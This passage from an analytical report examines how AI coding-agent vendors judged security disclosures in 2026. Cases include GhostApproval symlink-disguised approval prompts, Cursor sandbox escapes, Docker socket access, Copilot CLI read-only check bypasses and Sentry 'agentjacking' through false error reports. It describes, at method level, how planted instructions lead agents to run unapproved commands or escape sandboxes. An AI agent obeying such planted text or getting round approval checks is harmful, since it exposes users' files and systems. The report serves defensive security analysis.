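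Booth and colleagues devote most of the paper to questions, including how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how to revoke an agent's keys, and how to connect its actions to a person's authorisation. They initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources because organisations have more control over their own agents.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In a later blog post, NIST draws on these responses to warn against shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad access, agents that run under a local user's account, and too much reliance on human approval. A typical coding agent on a developer's laptop could easily have all five problems.

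Experts outside NIST also consider the subject urgent. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank work on AI security by importance, and permission frameworks for agents came third. The report discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

NCCoE's page for the NIST project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* now calls AI agents "SI agents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". NIST has released a summary of the comments it received and is accepting feedback on a rolling basis. It plans to publish a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories, but for now companies have to design their own arrangements from existing standards.

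## How vendors judge security reports and what they change

Researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor privately before they publish it, and the vendor then decides whether the behaviour is a fault. It compares the report with its threat model, which sets out what the product should protect, which attackers it should withstand and which risks are the user's responsibility. A vendor can agree that a report is accurate and still close it because the behaviour falls outside the threat model.

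A vendor that accepts a report may patch the flaw, pay the researcher and request a CVE identifier, the number that public databases use for a flaw. It may also do one of these without the others. *BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat conference presentation, covers eleven coding agents and counts 21 reported flaws that let an unapproved command run, but at most five CVE identifiers. Cursor had three of the flaws and Amazon's Kiro had four, all without an identifier. A company that tracks its risks through CVE entries would miss most of the 21, including any that the vendor fixed without announcing it.

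### Written rules for what counts

GitHub's bug bounty rules for Copilot exclude prompt injection reports that show only that planted text influenced the model. A report must demonstrate a concrete result, such as a leak from another repository or an action that ran without the required confirmation. If the user accepts a change that Copilot described, GitHub considers the outcome the user's decision ("Copilot proposes; you decide"). GitHub applies similar limits to its MCP server. A "read-only" label on a tool is only advice to the agent, so a report must show that the server exceeded what the user's token allows.

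These rules are practical because nobody knows how to make a model ignore all planted instructions, and a vendor that counted every successful injection as a bug would receive thousands of reports it couldn't fix. The rules also rely on the user understanding the change before accepting it.

Google made a similar distinction for its Antigravity editor. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google's public list of known issues included data theft and code execution through prompt injection, which made such reports ineligible for rewards. However, *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes a Google rule that invites reports if the user had turned off automatic execution of terminal commands. A user who has turned it off expects to approve each command, so a command that runs without approval bypasses a control the product claims to provide.

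GitHub's response to a report on Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, is harder to reconcile with its rules. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes how planted instructions could make the agent download and run a program without approval, because the harness misclassified a command as read-only. PromptArmor reported this on 25 February 2026. GitHub confirmed the findings and closed the report the next day, calling it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". GitHub's published rules describe an action taken without the required confirmation as eligible, though GitHub may have adopted that wording later.

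Eight days after GitHub closed PromptArmor's report, an advisory appeared for another way past the same read-only check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) records this second bypass as a vulnerability. In its reply to PromptArmor, GitHub didn't explain why it considered the risk low, so it is hard to tell why the two cases were treated differently.

### The GhostApproval dispute

In the GhostApproval tests, several agents' approval prompts showed the harmless name of a link instead of the sensitive file it pointed to. Wiz reported this to six vendors between 12 February and 5 March 2026. Amazon, Google and Cursor accepted it as a vulnerability. Amazon released its fix after 83 days and Google after 85.

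Anthropic answered within a day and closed the report as "Informative". It argued that the user had made two decisions, first to trust the folder and then to approve the edit, and that a malicious link inside a trusted folder was outside its threat model.

This position is defensible because Claude Code runs a project's hooks once the user trusts the folder, so an attacker who controls the project already has easier ways to run code than a disguised link. Anthropic's other decisions are also consistent with treating the user's trust decision as the security boundary. For example, when a project could run code before the user had answered the trust dialog, the company treated that as a vulnerability and fixed it.

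Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. A user who sees the name of a settings file can't meaningfully decide about a file that controls who may log in, so the consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz didn't claim to settle whether a tool should protect users from deceptive projects or leave them to spot the deception. It said that the majority of vendors had chosen to fix the problem, but by its own count only three of the six had.

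Wiz has the better argument about the prompt. If trusting the folder were enough to authorise every edit, Claude Code would not need to show prompts for individual edits. Anthropic's argument is more relevant to how serious the flaw is, since the attack works only on someone who has opened and trusted a malicious project.

Anthropic and Wiz also disagreed less about how the product should behave than about who was responsible for the outcome. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that the link warning had come from Anthropic's own security work and that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply. Anthropic dates the warning to before the report, so it had apparently already decided that the prompt should reveal the link. But if Wiz tested the later version listed in its summary, the warning failed to appear when it was needed.

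Augment acknowledged its reports on 24 February and promised an update. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 113 days to acknowledge its report. Wiz's summary lists both fixes as in progress, but neither company had sent further news by publication on 8 July. *Symlink Trick Bypasses Approval Safeguards in 6 Major AI Coding Assistants* (Callahan, 2026) also describes both products as unpatched in July. Users of either product can check its release notes for a symlink fix before opening an unfamiliar project.

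### Cursor's reversal and a shared identifier

On 19 February 2026, the security company Cato Networks reported two ways to escape Cursor's sandbox. According to *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), Cursor rejected both reports four days later because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers, even ordinary, reputable ones. Cato then went directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports on 26 February. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws.

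When Cursor first rejected the reports, it confused how the attack arrived with what had failed. The planted text could come through an MCP server, but the fault was in Cursor's own sandbox, which should contain the agent no matter who wrote its instructions. Cursor later rated the flaws critical, though Ravia mentions no change in the evidence. A researcher who accepted the initial rejection might never have got a fix.

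Sources disagree about which report CVE-2026-50549 belongs to. Wiz and Mascellino link it to GhostApproval, while Ravia links it to Cato's second flaw. The official entry, MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), supports Ravia. It describes an agent that writes outside the project without approval after a path check fails, and can then disable the sandbox. In Wiz's test, by contrast, the user saw a proposed edit and accepted it.

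MITRE's entry for Cato's other flaw, *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), has a reservation time one millisecond earlier, which suggests that somebody requested the two numbers together. Neither fact completely rules out Wiz's account, because the official entry doesn't name a finder, and Cursor may have used one number for two reports about links that it fixed in the same version.

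The confusion also makes it unclear how quickly Cursor responded to Wiz. Wiz dates the fix to 5 June, 98 days after its report. If version 3.0 contained the fix when it came out on 2 April, the wait was 34 days. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) gives its publication date as 25 June, so users who update only when a database lists a flaw would have waited 84 days after the release of version 3.0.

### Different verdicts on similar flaws

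Three vendors responded differently to Pillar Security's finding about Docker. If the user had turned on network access, a sandboxed agent could use Docker's service to do things the sandbox prohibited. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that Cursor rated this as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that Codex shouldn't behave this way and paid for the report, but classified it as informational and declined to request a CVE identifier. OpenAI explained that Codex's current permission system blocks connections of this kind unless the user's profile allows them. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already explained the risk.

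*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists the Docker flaw as fixed in all three products, and some news coverage repeated this, but Lisichkin's detailed account describes a fix only in Cursor. OpenAI's position is reasonable if the default does block the connection, because the user then has to open it. Gemini CLI's answer is less reliable because it protects only people who have read the relevant page and remember it when they turn on the network.

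Google's verdicts on reports about Antigravity varied. It accepted two of Pillar's findings as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, because an attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a malicious repository. The Next Web reported in July that Google hadn't patched either. Pillar objects that developers open other people's repositories all the time, so getting a user to trust a malicious one isn't much of an obstacle.

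Earlier in the year, Google had fixed another of Pillar's findings, which bypassed Antigravity's stricter Secure Mode. CyberScoop reports that Pillar submitted it on 6 January, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a reward. In that attack, one of the agent's own tools ran the code. One of the downgraded findings also bypassed Secure Mode, but there the agent wrote a settings file that the editor ran later. Google may consider the delayed route less likely to succeed, but a user who turned on Secure Mode to stop unapproved code would care about both.

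### Sentry and the gap between threat models

Agentjacking involved two companies' products, an error tracker that accepted false reports and an agent that followed the advice in them. Tenet reported it to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Forkast reports that Sentry acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one piece of text.

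Sentry's argument has some merit, because its service has to accept reports from strangers' browsers and can't reliably tell real crashes from invented ones. But an agent vendor can also disclaim responsibility. Cursor first told Cato that misuse of MCP servers was out of scope. GitHub doesn't reward reports of prompt injection alone, and it puts repository text that steers a model in that category. A flaw in how two products work together can therefore fall outside both companies' threat models, even if each has applied its own rules correctly.

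Fixing Sentry alone wouldn't remove the problem. Forkast cites a report that the same pattern exists in the monitoring services Datadog and PagerDuty and in the issue tracker Jira. Agent vendors can better limit the damage because they control what the agent can do after it reads a false report from any of these services.

### What changed in each product

The table gives the date each vendor received the report, unless it says otherwise, and the position when the sources were published.

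| Case | Date | Verdict | Kind of change | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostApproval, Amazon Q | 5 March 2026 | Vulnerability | Corrected check | Installations that block automatic updates |
| GhostApproval, Antigravity | 26 February 2026 | Vulnerability | Corrected check | Versions before 1.19.6 |
| GhostApproval, Cursor | 27 February 2026 | Vulnerability | Corrected check | Versions before 3.0 |
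| GhostApproval, Claude Code | 14 February 2026 | Outside the threat model | Clearer prompt, which Anthropic dates to before the report | Users who approve without reading the warning |
| GhostApproval, Augment | 12 and 14 February 2026 | Acknowledged | No change by July | Files outside the project, which the agent could read and write without asking |
| GhostApproval, Windsurf | 2 March 2026 | Acknowledged | No change by July | Files the agent could write before the user answered |
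| Cato's two flaws, Cursor | 19 February 2026 | Rejected, then critical | Corrected check | Versions before 3.0 |
| Docker access, Cursor | Published July 2026 | High severity | Corrected check | Older versions |
| Docker access, Codex | Published July 2026 | Informational, with a reward | No specific fix; OpenAI points to a safer default | Users who allow the connection |
| Docker access, Gemini CLI | Published July 2026 | Documented risk | No change | Users who turn on network access |
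| Two Pillar findings, Antigravity | Published July 2026 | Valid but downgraded | No change by July | Users who trust a malicious project |
| Prompt injection, Antigravity | November 2025 | Known issues | New documentation | Data theft and code execution |
| Agentjacking, Sentry | 3 June 2026 | Not defensible | Filter for one text | False reports with other wording |
| Read-only check, Copilot CLI | 25 February 2026 | Known issue, low risk | No change announced | Commands the check misjudges |
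| Command approval, Roo Code | Published October 2026 | None; project closed | No change | Every version, with automatic approval on |

A corrected check protects users who never learn about the flaw, provided they install the update. It is therefore the best outcome when software can detect the flaw, such as a link leading outside the project. A clearer prompt reaches the same users but works only if they read it, and Anthropic's hired testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

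Changing a default can protect against more than the reported attack. When Google stopped Gemini CLI from automatically trusting project folders in unattended runs, it blocked any harmful setting in an untrusted folder, including ones nobody had reported.

Of the ways a vendor can respond to a security report, documenting the problem protects users least. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* says Google began its public list of known risks after researchers started reporting problems with the new editor. The list disclosed the risks honestly and saved researchers from submitting duplicates, but it didn't make people using Antigravity at the time any safer.

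Roo Code had no vendor left to make any of these changes, because the project closed five months before the advisory that Cornelißen describes. An advisory can still warn the remaining users, but only those who look for it, because the software will never prompt them to update.

### Flaws that return

A patch corrects one product's code, but the assumption behind the fault can survive elsewhere in that product or in others. Git's settings, for example, can name programs for Git to run. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26268* records that Cursor let the agent change these settings from inside the sandbox until version 2.5. Pillar later found that the agent could bypass Cursor's protection by using a Git folder the rules didn't recognise, which Cursor fixed in 3.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45033* (2026) describes a related fault in Copilot CLI, present until version 1.0.43, in which a Git folder hidden inside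 a project could cause code to run. All three faults came from treating part of a project as harmless data although Git would act on it.

Checks for read-only commands have also failed repeatedly. The Copilot CLI flaw that became public in March 2026 relied on a shell feature that can hide one command inside another. Mistral's Vibe mishandled the same kind of feature until September, six months after the Copilot advisory. Vendors could read their competitors' advisories and test their own products for each fault instead of waiting for a researcher to do it.

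Some agents share code. Google built Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, and Embrace The Red found that flaws reported to Windsurf in May 2025 were still present in Google's product that November. The copies can also diverge, as when Google fixed GhostApproval and Windsurf didn't. Roo Code began as a copy of another agent, Cline, and Kilo Code began as a copy of Roo Code. Cline and Kilo Code are still in development, so their maintainers have good reason to check for the fault that will remain unfixed in Roo Code.

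A vendor's assumption about users can also persist after a fix. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-32018* reproduces an earlier Cursor advisory about an agent that could write outside the project. According to the advisory, users would probably notice such an edit because Cursor displayed the edited file for review. Cursor fixed the fault in version 0.48.7 but continued to rely on the display. GhostApproval later showed that the display could name the wrong file.

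Cohen and colleagues recommend changes that address the assumptions more directly. They want sandboxes to deny access by default, and agents to get explicit approval before they create or change a file that makes another program run something. They also want software to record whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file, so that an editor could refuse to run settings the agent had just written. Pillar sells a product that tracks where files come from, so it benefits if customers agree. Such a record would still help protect files that no vendor has thought to list, but every editor and extension that acts on project files would have to check it before running anything.
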